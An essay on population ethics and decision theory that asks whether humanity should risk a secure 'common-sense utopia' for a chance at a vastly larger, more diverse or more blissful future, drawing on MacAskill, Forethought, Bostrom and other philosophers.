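# Whether a good future is worth risking for a larger, more diverse or more blissful one

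## The choice between a secure good future and a chance at a far greater one

Whether humanity should risk a good future for the chance of a much greater one is a question in ethics and decision theory. It matters most to longtermists, who hold that much of what is morally at stake today lies in the far future, and they disagree about the answer. In the standard example, one option is a guaranteed common-sense utopia, which is a free, happy, diverse and peaceful civilisation that keeps to about one solar system. The other is a 10% chance of such a civilisation at 20 times the size, and a 90% chance of extinction. If 20 times the size means 20 times the value, the gamble has twice the expected value of the guaranteed utopia, yet it looks like a terrible idea.

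William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford, posed this choice on 17 March 2025 in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate that Tremlett (2025) hosted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that "it seems problematic to choose the gamble". He had started with a more extreme version, in which the gamble had a one in 10^22 chance of producing an ideal society around every star within reach. Classical utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total happiness minus suffering, favours even that gamble, and MacAskill thought this was the theory's worst problem.

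Tyler John, another participant, asked whether MacAskill was really objecting to fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good can be better than a certain, very good outcome. MacAskill replied with the 10% gamble. Ten per cent is not a tiny chance, so a rule for ignoring very small probabilities would not affect this gamble. But he added that views on which extra size counts for less and less are "also really problematic", and that he had no positive view he was excited about.

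### Common-sense utopia and the scale of what humanity could reach

In MacAskill's first description, common-sense utopia has a very large population with very high wellbeing. People can do almost anything that does not harm others, science is complete, war is over and Earth is a natural paradise again. The society never leaves the solar system, and it ends once the Sun has passed through its red giant phase, in about five billion years. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, adds that a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy, and that they choose among a diverse range of groups and cultures. Animals and non-biological minds suffer very little.

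The two descriptions together imply that the secure future is already enormous. If a hundred billion people are alive at any one time for five billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be about 5 × 10^18 lives, some 600 million times the number of people alive today.

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calculates the size of the "affectable universe", the region that anything leaving Earth now could ever reach at the speed of light. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light leaving now will never reach anything more than 16.5 billion light years away. The region contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. MacAskill's figure of 10^22 is the middle of that range. If each star could support one common-sense utopia, the largest reachable civilisation would be 10^22 times the size of the one in the sure option.

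These are upper bounds. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter. Ord also assumes the standard cosmological model, and a different account of dark energy could change these estimates a great deal. Such corrections hardly affect the argument over the gamble, since dividing 10^22 by a thousand still leaves 10^19.

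The prize in the standard gamble is two trillion people, or twenty times a hundred billion, which is modest compared with grander futures. *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, an essay on what physics permits, gives populations of at least 10 trillion for habitats in the solar system, 10^29 for the Milky Way and 10^38 for settlement between galaxies. On these figures, two trillion people would fit inside the solar system, so reluctance to gamble cannot come only from the difficulty of picturing 10^22 stars.

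Ord finds that the affectable universe loses only about one part in five billion of its volume each year, and that a delay of 100 million years would put about 2% of the galaxies out of reach. A civilisation that had secured common-sense utopia could therefore take a very long time to make expansion safe and still reach nearly all the galaxies. It would face something like the standard gamble only if securing the good future closed off the greater one, or if the chance at the greater one came only once. Either could result from lock-in, a state of values, institutions or power that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

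### What the greater future adds, and what some want secured first

A future can be greater in size, diversity or ecstasy. Size means more lives, in more places or over a longer time. Diversity means more kinds of life, mind and culture, including kinds that no human could live now. Ecstasy means better peak experiences. *What kinds of grand futures are there?* lists possible good futures, with examples of each. In the "modest" ones, people lead idyllic lives and nothing very strange happens. In others, humanity remakes itself into more varied forms. In still others, it finds extreme states of bliss and perhaps spreads them widely.

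A future can be larger, more diverse or more blissful without being all three. A universe full of copies of one blissful mind would be large and ecstatic but have almost no diversity. Twenty common-sense utopias side by side might be larger than one without being more diverse or more blissful. Someone could think that the thousandth identical galaxy is worth very little and that a new kind of mind is worth a lot, or the reverse.

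MacAskill's gamble varies only the size of the future. In the later *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's name on the forum) compare common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a one-in-ten chance of producing "a truly best-case future" and otherwise ends in extinction a few centuries from now. They leave open what makes that future best, so it could be larger, more varied and more blissful all at once. They report that intuition strongly favours common-sense utopia, though this is their own reading and not a survey result, and they argue that the intuition is mistaken.

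On the other side of the choice stand four minimal conditions, which some people want secured before anything else:

- Diversity: many different ways of living continue, and no single pattern replaces the rest.
- Autonomy: people direct their own lives, so that a population of contented beings with no say in anything would not be enough.
- No astronomical suffering: the future does not contain suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth, a live worry for Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, who thought space colonisation more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it.
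- The survival of human culture: what people have made and handed down goes on, among descendants who recognise it as their own.

A future needs enough diversity to count as good. Diversity beyond that is an extra, with no obvious stopping point.

Common-sense utopia, as described, meets all four conditions. Extinction fails three of them and meets the one about suffering only because no civilisation remains to cause any. The standard gamble has no outcome worse than extinction. Many real attempts to create a vast future would be more dangerous, because a civilisation that spreads widely could also spread misery.

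### How gambles measure the value of a future

The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Calculating it requires a value function, which gives each outcome a number. It is not obvious where these numbers could come from, because nobody has an independent way to measure the worth of a civilisation.

The usual way to assign quantities of value to futures is to compare gambles. MacAskill and finm define future X as twice as good as future Y if and only if a 50–50 gamble between X and extinction is as good as Y for certain. Other multiples work the same way, so X is ten times as good as Y if a 10% chance of X, with extinction otherwise, is as good as Y for certain.

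A formula for the standard gamble and its relatives follows directly. Let S be the secure future, G the greater one and E extinction, and let v be the value function. A gamble that gives G with probability p and E otherwise has the expected value

p × v(G) + (1 − p) × v(E).

The break-even probability is the p at which this equals v(S). Solving for it gives

p = (v(S) − v(E)) / (v(G) − v(E)).

With extinction set at 0, as Forethought does, this becomes p = v(S)/v(G). The gamble is better than the secure future when the real chance of the greater future is above this figure, and worse when it is below. Setting extinction at 0 moves the zero point of the scale, as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does, but doesn't change the break-even probability.

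On a linear view, twice the resources, equally well used, yield twice the value, without limit. The larger civilisation in the standard gamble is then worth 20 common-sense utopias, and the break-even probability is 1/20, or 5%. The gamble offers 10%, which is twice what it needs. Other valuations of the same larger civilisation give quite different results:

| Value of the 20-fold future, in common-sense utopias | Break-even probability | Expected value of the standard gamble |
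|---|---|---|
| 20 (a linear view) | 5% | 2 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 4.5 (value grows with the square root of size) | 22% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.2 |

The formula can also be used to infer a person's values from their choices. Someone who ranks gambles by expected value and prefers the sure thing must count the 20-fold future as less than ten times as good as common-sense utopia. They can still think the larger future is much better, and would accept the gamble if the odds improved enough.

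Defenders of the gamble cannot justify it just by saying that 20 utopias are worth 20 times as much as one. If values are defined by which gambles are worth taking, that claim means that a 5% chance of the larger future, with extinction otherwise, is as good as the smaller future for certain, which is what their opponents deny. They need a separate argument that value rises in proportion to the number of utopias, for example that a happy life here is worth the same however many happy lives there are elsewhere.

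On the cosmic scale, the linear view quickly leads to fanaticism. Forethought compares a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If the near-best future uses each of 10^22 stars as well as common-sense utopia uses its one, the break-even probability is one in 10^22, and the gamble has an expected value of 10^17 common-sense utopias.

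### What expected-value reasoning requires

So far the calculation has taken for granted that one should rank gambles by expected value at all. The best-known defence is a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It starts from a ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Forethought applies the theorem to the question of which prospects are better, as opposed to which ones a particular person prefers, and lists four axioms:

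- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of the same third thing does not change which of them is better.

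Independence is the least obvious of these. Suppose an asteroid has a one-in-three chance of destroying the Earth before anyone can choose between common-sense utopia and the gamble. The risk is the same for both options, so it should not change which is better.

If a ranking satisfies all four axioms, there is a value function on which the better prospect always has the higher expected value. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. But the axioms constrain only the form of the ranking. They do not determine whether happiness, freedom, variety or anything else makes a future good, or how fast value grows with any of them. If value grows with the square root of size, for example, every axiom can still hold, but the standard gamble is worth less than half of the sure thing. Expected-value reasoning therefore does not by itself require value to grow linearly with size,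 and someone can turn the gamble down without violating the axioms.

The total view alone does not settle the matter either. On this view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing, so the 20-fold civilisation is better than the smaller one. But this ranks outcomes rather than gambles, and the square-root view ranks outcomes in the same order. The 5% figure also requires the assumption that a gamble's value is its expected total wellbeing. Classical utilitarians normally assume this, and MacAskill and finm make the assumption explicit by calling the view "risk-neutral" total utilitarianism.

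Some refusals do break an axiom. A person who would turn down the greater future at any odds short of certainty, even with a 99.9999% chance of success, violates continuity. The framework therefore excludes any strict rule that puts the minimal conditions first whatever the odds. A person who thinks that the two futures are not comparable violates completeness. Forethought accepts that some moral views have no value function of this kind and leaves them aside. This is a substantial restriction, because it is natural to claim that futures so unlike each other are incomparable.

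### A better prospect and a right choice

We use a theory of what is good to judge how good each outcome is, and a theory of choice under risk to get from those values and the outcomes' probabilities to a decision. Maximising expected value is one theory of choice under risk, and some others give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Someone could believe that 20 utopias of equally happy lives contain exactly 20 times as much good as one, and still, out of caution, choose one secure utopia over a chance at 20.

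When offered the standard gamble, this cautious person makes the same choice as someone who thinks extra size adds little value. If gambles are the only measure of value, it is hard to tell the two apart from one choice. Their choices can differ over many gambles, because giving extra weight to the worst outcomes generally violates the independence axiom, while the square-root view never does. But calling the first person cautious at all requires a measure of the good that does not come from gambles, such as a count of happy lives.

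One can also think that the gamble is the better prospect but that taking it would be wrong. Forethought notes that a moral view can satisfy all the axioms without always recommending the best outcome. Similarly, MacAskill (2025) asks in *Better Futures* which futures are good, but does not claim that people should always maximise the good by any means. He lists other considerations, including special obligations to people alive now. In Tremlett's symposium, Lukas Gloor liked common-sense utopia for a related reason. It ensures continuity for existing people, many of whom have life goals that need few resources, and he did not want the interests of merely possible people to outweigh theirs.

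An early extinction would kill everyone now alive, and most of them never agreed to the risk. This is a strong objection to imposing the gamble, but it is much weaker against MacAskill and finm's version, where extinction comes only after a few hundred years and most people alive today could live out their lives. Anyone who still prefers common-sense utopia in that version probably has a reason to do with the futures themselves.

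## The minimal conditions and how strictly they could come first

One such reason could be that no amount of extra size or bliss can make up for the loss of culture, freedom or variety. This idea underlies the four minimal conditions. Hardly anyone disputes that astronomical suffering would be bad, but the other three conditions need an argument, because a future could fail any of them and still contain an enormous amount of happiness.

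### Why human culture should survive

Knutzen argues in *Unfinished Business* (2023) that extinction would be bad partly because it would leave important human projects incomplete. His main example is science, whose goal is the systematic comprehension of nature. Each generation can get closer to that goal. He assumes that art has no such goal, so people can keep making it but can't finish it. He therefore distinguishes progress-value, the value of advancing or completing a project, from perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going.

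Knutzen thinks progress matters because it is meaningful, not only because it makes people better off. Suppose humanity could either last a long time with little cultural life, or last a shorter time and reach its full cultural potential, with the same average welfare in both cases. The longer future contains more total welfare, but he thinks people have some reason to choose the shorter one because it seems more meaningful.

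This helps explain the reluctance to gamble. Extinction would end every unfinished project, and twenty civilisations would not understand nature twenty times as well as one. But the argument weakens once the projects are finished, and in MacAskill's first description of common-sense utopia, science is already complete. Knutzen accepts that individual lives can be rich in meaning after cultural progress stops, but he thinks such a future would lack meaning in another sense. If a greater future opened up new projects, his argument would be a reason to take some risk for it.

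Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses a principle of Thomas Hurka's that strengthens this worry. On Hurka's principle, the first proof of a theorem or the first ascent of a mountain is the most valuable, and repetitions are worth less and less, down to nothing. Over five billion years, it could become hard to keep finding new achievements of this kind.

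A different argument comes from Cohen (2011), who in *Rescuing conservatism* defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. His example is a fine statue that someone destroys to make a slightly better one. Anyone who does this happily treats the statue as a mere container for aesthetic value. By the same reasoning, we should not trade existing human culture for a somewhat better successor.

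Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, thinks Cohen's principle covers too much. Nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. The principle also gives the wrong answer about restoration. If we had a valuable forgery of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, the principle would give us a reason to keep the forgery and no reason to swap it for the original. The sensation example suggests that a conservative has no objection to better pleasures as such, only to losing what they might displace.

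In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about the future come from our disposition to sustain the things we value, not from a duty to promote the good. As Nebel explains, Scheffler holds that we can value only what we are attached to, that attachment requires acquaintance, and that we can be acquainted only with what exists. So we can value human culture now, but not yet a civilisation that might replace it. Knutzen objects that this view gives no direct weight to development, and that each generation might as well want its culture never to change. The two views therefore disagree about what the condition requires. If our descendants gradually became something we would not recognise, Knutzen could count this as success, while Scheffler might count it as loss.

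Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers the view that humanity has value for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain it. Mogensen points out that this would explain why most people want humanity to continue indefinitely but don't want to maximise the number of people alive at any one time. These preferences are close to those in the standard gamble. But he doubts that humanity deserves this kind of protection, because people are capable of great evil and are driving other species to extinction, which a conservative about nature has special reason to regret. Mogensen also thinks that a conservative would presumably not regard radically alien descendants as human. If so, a very diverse future could fail the culture condition even if everyone in it flourished.

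In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener starts from the strangeness of such descendants. He imagines far-future people who can sense magnetic fields and enjoy "schmusic", a performance in which magnets move around the audience. Because nobody alive today can appreciate what would make schmusic good, he argues, working to bring it about would be inauthentic, a bit like praising a soup after losing one's sense of taste. He also argues that a mother who raises a happy child gets more meaning from the child's life than a sperm donor does, because that life reflects her character and concerns, and that our relation to people a million years from now is much more like the donor's.

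Riedener argues against the idea that we should care as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries. His argument weakens our reasons to gamble for new minds and unknown ecstasies, but not for twenty common-sense utopias, whose goods are as familiar as those of one. It also weakens our reasons to secure most of a common-sense utopia's future, because after a million years its art may be as strange to us as schmusic. He assumes that a good life consists at least partly of things like friendship and achievement, and accepts that if pleasure were all that mattered, we could care authentically about it however far in the future it occurred.

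How much strangeness to expect is partly an empirical question. Nicholas Agar argues that people should avoid radical enhancement because it would alienate them from what they now value, even if it gave them objectively better things to value. In *Enhancement and the conservative bias*, Davies (2017) doubts that cognitive or anti-ageing enhancements would change people's outlook as severely as Agar predicts. If Davies is right, people could live much longer and think much better while carrying on a recognisably human culture.

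All these arguments give us some reason to preserve human culture, but they don't easily support the claim that no gain could justify risking it. Nebel says explicitly that the conservative's reason can be outweighed. It might easily outweigh the gain from a slightly better replacement but not the gain from a vastly better one.

### Autonomy, diversity and what people already want

People usually argue for autonomy as a condition by describing a future without it. Forethought describes a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings with no meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective list theory, which counts goods such as knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure, this future might lose almost everything of value. A hedonist, who thinks only conscious experience matters, could object that a world of striving and friendship wastes resources that could have supported happiness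 machines.

So anyone who makes autonomy a condition already rejects or at least doubts simple hedonism. A hedonist can still value autonomy as a safeguard, since people who run their own lives can often notice and fix what makes them miserable. But that gives no reason to refuse the machines if their bliss is certain to last.

Forethought imagines a similar test case for diversity, a future consisting almost entirely of identical lives, each optimised for wellbeing. If diversity matters in itself, such a future could be nearly worthless. Even if it doesn't, autonomy seems to require some diversity, because people can hardly choose how to live when only one way of living is available. Without a condition on diversity, human culture could also count as surviving even if only the dominant group's culture did. Knutzen concedes that science was historically limited to privileged classes from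 a few cultures, who sometimes pursued it at the expense of other people's projects.

The conditions also match what most people want. Lukas Gloor's argument in Tremlett's symposium implies that common-sense utopia already satisfies most of what existing people want for themselves and those they love. On this measure, common-sense utopia ranks close to the top of possible futures, and twenty such utopias would score hardly any higher than one.

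This is probably the most natural explanation of the intuition against gambling, but satisfied wishes are an uncertain guide to value. Forethought warns that future people could engineer their own preferences and so be delighted with circumstances that are mediocre compared with what was possible. Counting only the wishes of people alive now avoids this problem, but it leaves out nearly all of the 5 × 10^18 people who would live in common-sense utopia.

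### Strict priority

The strongest way to put the conditions first is lexical priority, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. We compare two options by the probability that the future meets all the conditions, and we consider anything else only if these probabilities are exactly equal.

Suppose policy A has a 90% chance of meeting the conditions and, if it succeeds, produces the best future humanity could achieve. Policy B has a 90.0000000001% chance and, if it succeeds, produces a future that only just meets them. Lexical priority ranks B above A because B is more likely to meet the conditions, by one in a trillion. It would still do so if A's future were a million times better. Two policies almost never have exactly the same chance of success, so how far a future exceeds the conditions would almost never affect a decision.

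Lexical priority also violates the continuity axiom, as does any view that rejects a gamble at all odds short of certainty. A guaranteed greater future that meets the conditions ranks above common-sense utopia, but a gamble on that future with any chance of extinction ranks below it. The axiom requires some probability at which the gamble and common-sense utopia are equally good, and under lexical priority there is none.

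This doesn't show that lexical priority is incoherent. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) sets out a theorem that Melvin Hausner proved in 1954. If we give up continuity but keep the other axioms, we can still compare gambles by expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers, which we compare in order. For the minimal conditions, the first number is the chance of meeting them and the second is the expected value of everything else. Someone who is happy with policy B can therefore reject continuity and still have coherent preferences. I think the example of the two policies is a better objection than the violation of continuity.

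The rule also faces problems over how much risk it tolerates. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that theories of this kind are in danger of becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. The minimal conditions face all three dangers. If they take priority only when an action is certain to violate them, they will almost never apply. If any risk at all triggers them, a civilisation would have to spend everything it could on tiny gains in security for as long as it lasted.

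One compromise is to ignore risks below some cut-off, say one in a million. This deals with policies A and B, but small risks add up. Ten thousand separate decisions, each with a 0.9-in-a-million risk of losing the secure future, carry a combined risk of about 0.9%. The rule would allow each decision taken separately but forbid a single plan that included them all. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends lexical priority against this family of objections and argues that it can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. But any defence has to explain how to count risks together for a civilisation that must make decisions for billions of years.

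### Settling for enough

A less strict approach is to set a threshold for what is good enough. Satisficing applies this to choice and permits any option that is good enough, even if a better one is available, while sufficiency is the claim that improvements above some threshold add no value. On either view, people who have common-sense utopia may turn down the gamble without having to show that the greater future is no better.

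Knutzen quotes a remark by the philosopher Susan Wolf that fits this approach. Once a life is "meaningful enough", she writes, a person may have no self-interested reason to add more meaning to it. Knutzen agrees that parents needn't want a maximally meaningful life for their child, but his reason is that meaning is only one part of the child's good, and more of it could crowd out the other parts. That supports settling for enough of one good when others compete with it, but not settling for enough good overall.

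The standard objection to satisficing is that it permits choosing a worse outcome for no reason. Suppose common-sense utopia is secure, and pressing a button would cure a billion of its people of a mild but chronic pain, without making anyone worse off or putting anyone at risk. Satisficing permits leaving the button alone, because life there is already good enough. It even permits pressing a second button that brings the pain back.

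One reply is to allow settling for less only when the better option has a downside. Curing the pain has none, so people must do it, while the gamble carries a 90% chance of extinction, so they may refuse. This seems right, but deciding how bad a downside must be to justify forgoing a given improvement means weighing the two against each other. Another reply is to use improvements above the threshold only to break ties. That brings back lexical priority and the problem of the one-in-a-trillion gain.

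The threshold is also hard to locate. In Tremlett's symposium, Tyler John considered the view that 10^12 people would be great but that more would add nothing, and called this "a really weird thing to have written in the stars". Whether the gamble is worth taking depends heavily on the exact number. Suppose value is proportional to population up to the threshold and flat above it. Common-sense utopia has 10^11 people and the 20-fold future has 2 × 10^12. With a threshold of 10^11, the larger future is no better and nobody should gamble. With John's 10^12, it is ten times as good, and the standard gamble exactly breaks even. With 10^13, it is twenty times as good, and the gamble is clearly worth taking.

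Defenders can reply that the threshold should come from the conditions and not from a head count, and that it may be vague, just as nobody can say exactly how many options a person needs to be autonomous. These replies are reasonable, but a vague threshold suggests that value levels off gradually, in which case improvements just above it still add some value.

One problem with a threshold for probabilities is that it violates independence, the principle that a chance of the same outcome under both options should make no difference to the choice between them. Take the rule "choose the best future among the options with at least a 99% chance of meeting the conditions". It forbids swapping a certain utopia for a greater future with a 98.5% chance of success. Now suppose people first toss a coin, and they get the certain utopia if it lands heads but choose between the two futures if it lands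 tails. The plan to gamble on tails has a 99.25% chance of meeting the conditions, so the rule allows it. But if the coin lands tails, the rule forbids them to carry out the plan.

### A large but finite weight

A third approach gives the conditions most of the value but not all of it. Let a future that fails them score 0, the same as extinction, and let a future that meets them score

v = 0.8 + 0.2q.

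Here q runs from 0 to 1 and measures everything above the conditions, such as size, extra variety and ecstasy. The best feasible future, which Forethought places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has q = 1. (Futures with astronomical suffering may be worse than extinction and would need negative scores.)

If common-sense utopia only just meets the conditions, it scores 0.8. Since the best feasible future scores 1 and extinction scores 0, a gamble between them breaks even when the chance of success is 80%. The standard gamble has only a 10% chance of success, so even if its prize is the best feasible future, its expected value is 0.1, far below 0.8. Lesser prizes require better odds. A future with q = 0.5 scores 0.9, so its break-even probability is about 89%.

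This ranking satisfies all four axioms because it compares expected values. It also avoids the problem with policies A and B, because the one-in-a-trillion gain in security now counts for about as little as it should. A ranks higher if its future has a q above roughly 4 × 10^-12. Someone who wants a stricter ranking can raise the weight on the conditions. If the conditions account for 99% of the value, the break-even probability is 99%, and the ranking approaches strict priority as the weight approaches 100%.

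The finite weight also helps with a puzzle that Barrington (2022) describes in *Deontological decision theory*. Moral absolutists want to allow small risks of violating a duty for the sake of good consequences, but not large risks. A value function that does this is hard to find, because if some amount of good outweighs a small risk, a larger amount should outweigh a larger risk. The formula above avoids this by limiting how much good is available. Starting from a secure utopia, a 5% risk of extinction is worth taking for any future with a q above about 0.21, but no future is worth a risk of more than 20%. An absolutist may not be satisfied, since on this view large risks are wrong only because the available gains are too small.

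The advice is different when nothing is secure yet. Suppose a cautious plan has a 50% chance of producing common-sense utopia, and an ambitious plan has a 45% chance of producing the best feasible future. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, the best feasible future 1 and failure 0, the cautious plan has an expected value of 0.40 and the ambitious one 0.45. The ambitious plan is therefore better, although strict priority for the minimal conditions would require choosing the cautious one. Nick Bostrom's maxipok would probably also support the cautious plan, but it is a rule of thumb, not a theory of value.

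The basis for the 0.8 is less clear. Forethought gives common-sense utopia this score on two bounded views, purely as an illustration, and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. Choosing 0.8 means refusing any gamble with less than an 80% chance of success, which is a preference that still needs justifying. The justification has to come from the arguments for culture, autonomy and diversity, plus some reason to think that the value of everything else is limited. If value grows in proportion to size without limit, common-sense utopia has far less than 80% of the value of a future across 10^22 stars.

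### Value as a product of factors

So far, we have treated a future that meets the minimal conditions as safe, meaning that it is sure to have most of the available value. Forethought suggests a view on which it is not. The value of a future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that a low score on any one of them makes the total low. A future of happy, free clones would then fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity, as would a future of happy, varied drones engineered without autonomy. Similarly, severe depression or chronic pain can spoil a person's life even if it is going well in every other way.

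In Forethought's toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The average of one factor is 1/2, so the expected value of the product of five is (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only about 0.034. Even at the 99.99th percentile, the score is about 0.64. If we treat that as the best feasible future, we can work out when a gamble on it, with extinction otherwise, beats a secure future with given scores:

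| Secure future's scores on the five factors | Value | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all five | 0.59 | 92% |
| 0.8 on all five | 0.33 | 51% |
| 0.9 on four, 0.1 on the fifth | 0.066 | 10% |
| 0.5 on all five | 0.031 | 5% |

In the model, as defenders of the conditions believe, extra bliss can't make up for a total loss of autonomy. But a future that scores 0.5 on everything, which might count as meeting every condition, is worth only about a twentieth of the best feasible one. A single hidden flaw can also lower a future's value enough that risking it for a 10% chance of the best feasible future would break even.

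Forethought thinks such flaws are easy to miss. A free and happy society might ban its most valuable goods as unnatural, or lock in values it never properly examined, without noticing that anything was wrong. Forethought concludes that "there is often no safe option" that would be great on most reasonable moral views.

But the very low numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. A civilisation that gets one factor right is probably more likely to get the others right. If the five factors always had the same score, the expected value would be 1/6, more than five times as high. The number of factors is also somewhat arbitrary, since splitting diversity into two independent factors would halve the expected value without changing anything about the future. If even a serious failure left a factor at 0.5, so that each ranged from 0.5 to 1, the expected value would be about 0.24.

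Common-sense utopia is described as doing well on happiness, freedom and diversity, so it isn't a random draw. Its most likely weakness in this model is its size, which is the only thing the standard gamble changes. If size is one of the factors, having twenty times as many people can raise the size score to 1 at most, so a 10% chance of the larger future is worth taking only if common-sense utopia scores below 0.1 on size. We can't determine whether it does from the product model alone.

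### When the conditions conflict, or a future meets them only in part

The conditions can conflict. Free people might choose to create some suffering, and Forethought lists tolerating suffering for the sake of autonomy as one way a future could go badly wrong. They might also abandon the culture they inherited, or all drift towards the same way of life, and then a government could protect culture or diversity only by restricting freedom. Security can do damage too, because a society too anxious about moral error could, Forethought warns, become overbearing and paranoid and lose the openness it needs to improve.

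Strict priority for the whole set of conditions gives no guidance when a future can't meet all of them. We could rank the conditions, but then the smallest gain in the first would outweigh any loss in the rest. Knutzen treats a conflict between two valuable cultural projects as a question of justice. This seems a better model, because justice normally depends on what people can reasonably ask of each other rather than on a fixed ranking.

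Size makes partial success harder to judge. Human culture could survive in one small region of a vast civilisation, but autonomy concerns everyone in that civilisation. Suppose that 10% of the people in the 20-fold future have no say over their own lives. That future does fairly well by proportion, but it contains 200 billion unfree people, twice the population of common-sense utopia at any one time.

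An obvious way to give partial credit is to award 0.2 for each of the four conditions and up to 0.2 for everything else, but this has two odd results. A future of blissful and varied happiness machines that preserved human culture would lose 0.2 for autonomy but could gain the full 0.2 for extras, which would tie it with common-sense utopia at 0.8. Extinction would score 0.2 because it meets the condition on suffering, so the break-even probability for the best feasible future would fall from 80% to 75%. Scoring each future by its worst-met condition would avoid both results, but then improving any other condition would not raise the score.

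## Size: the case for taking the gamble

Whether a larger future is worth a risk depends on how much each further life adds. On the simplest view, each adds as much as the one before. Someone born into the last of twenty similar utopias can fall in love, do good work and grow old as happily as someone born into the first, and the existence of the other nineteen doesn't make her life any worse. If a future is good because of how well it goes for the people in it, her life seems to count as much as any of theirs.

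An opponent can agree that her life is just as good for her and still deny that it adds as much to the world. One argument against this denial appeals to separability, the principle that the value of what we do here does not depend on unaffected lives elsewhere. Suppose value grows with the square root of the number of utopias in the whole universe. If there are no utopias elsewhere, the standard gamble has an expected value of 0.45, while the sure thing has a value of 1. Then astronomers discover 400 alien utopias that we can never affect. The sure thing takes the total from 400 to 401, which has a value of 20.02. The gamble gives a 10% chance of 420 and a 90% chance of staying at 400, for an expected value of 20.05. The discovery would make the gamble the better choice, even though our decision makes no difference to the aliens.

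Forethought points out that at large scales linear views, and only linear views, are separable in the strong sense that each parcel of resources contributes independently to the total. Suppose instead that each further utopia adds 90% as much value as the one before. Twenty are then worth 8.8, and the standard gamble is worth only 0.88, less than the sure thing. If aliens already have a hundred utopias, everything we could add shrinks by the same factor, so the sure thing is still better. Someone who only wants our choices not to depend on distant aliens can therefore hold this view and refuse the gamble. To reach the linear view, we also have to claim that the amount of value we add stays the same however many utopias already exist.

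In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that overall value must be a weighted sum of individual welfare if two assumptions hold. The first is that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold both for what is good for each person and for what is good overall. The second is that two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone. If we also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal.

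Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed population, but a similar argument applies to possible people. If twenty sites each have room for one common-sense utopia, the standard gamble gives a 10% chance of filling all twenty and a 90% chance of filling none. A lottery could instead fill exactly two of the sites, drawn at random. Either way, each possible inhabitant has a 10% chance of existing. If only individual prospects matter, the gamble is as good as the lottery. The lottery guarantees two utopias, which is better than one, so the gamble is also better than one guaranteed utopia.

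This argument doesn't simply assume that value is proportional to size. Its most doubtful premise is that only individual prospects matter. Humanity is certain to survive under the lottery but has a 90% chance of disappearing, along with its culture, under the gamble. Anyone who thinks that humanity is valuable for its own sake, a view that Frick explores, can therefore prefer the lottery even though it gives no individual better prospects. The argument also treats a chance of existing as a benefit to a merely possible person, which many philosophers deny.

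If the argument works, the standard gamble has an expected value of 2, compared with 1 for declining it, and the same reasoning supports much more extreme bets. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so Forethought calculates that an ideal society spread over the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future (assuming that nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use). A linear theorist who already had the Milky Way should therefore stake it on a one-in-ten-billion chance of getting all the other reachable galaxies.

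### Why linear reasoning usually favours safety

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom worked out what linear value implies about delay. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each star can support 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster can hold 10^23 people at a time. Each century of delay in settling it then loses about 10^23 potential lives, or roughly 10^14 per second. If computers can run human minds, the loss is far greater. Bostrom assumed 10^42 operations per second for each star and 10^17 for each mind, which gives 10^38 minds in all and a loss of about 10^29 lives per second.

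Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than about speed, even though these figures seem to favor haste. A delay loses a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If a settled supercluster would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of its value, as much as one percentage point of existential risk would. Because galaxies last for several billion years, Bostrom wrote that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. As the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry notes, later writers usually use his phrase for the value lost through failed or flawed expansion, rather than through delay.

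As long as survival is the main constraint on the future's value, linear reasoning and caution lead to much the same choices. Suppose humanity could lower its risk of extinction from 10% to 9% by waiting a thousand years before it settles other stars. A linear theorist would wait, because the lower risk would add about 1.1% to the future's expected value and the delay would lose about a millionth of it. Someone who puts the minimal conditions first would also wait, but for different reasons.

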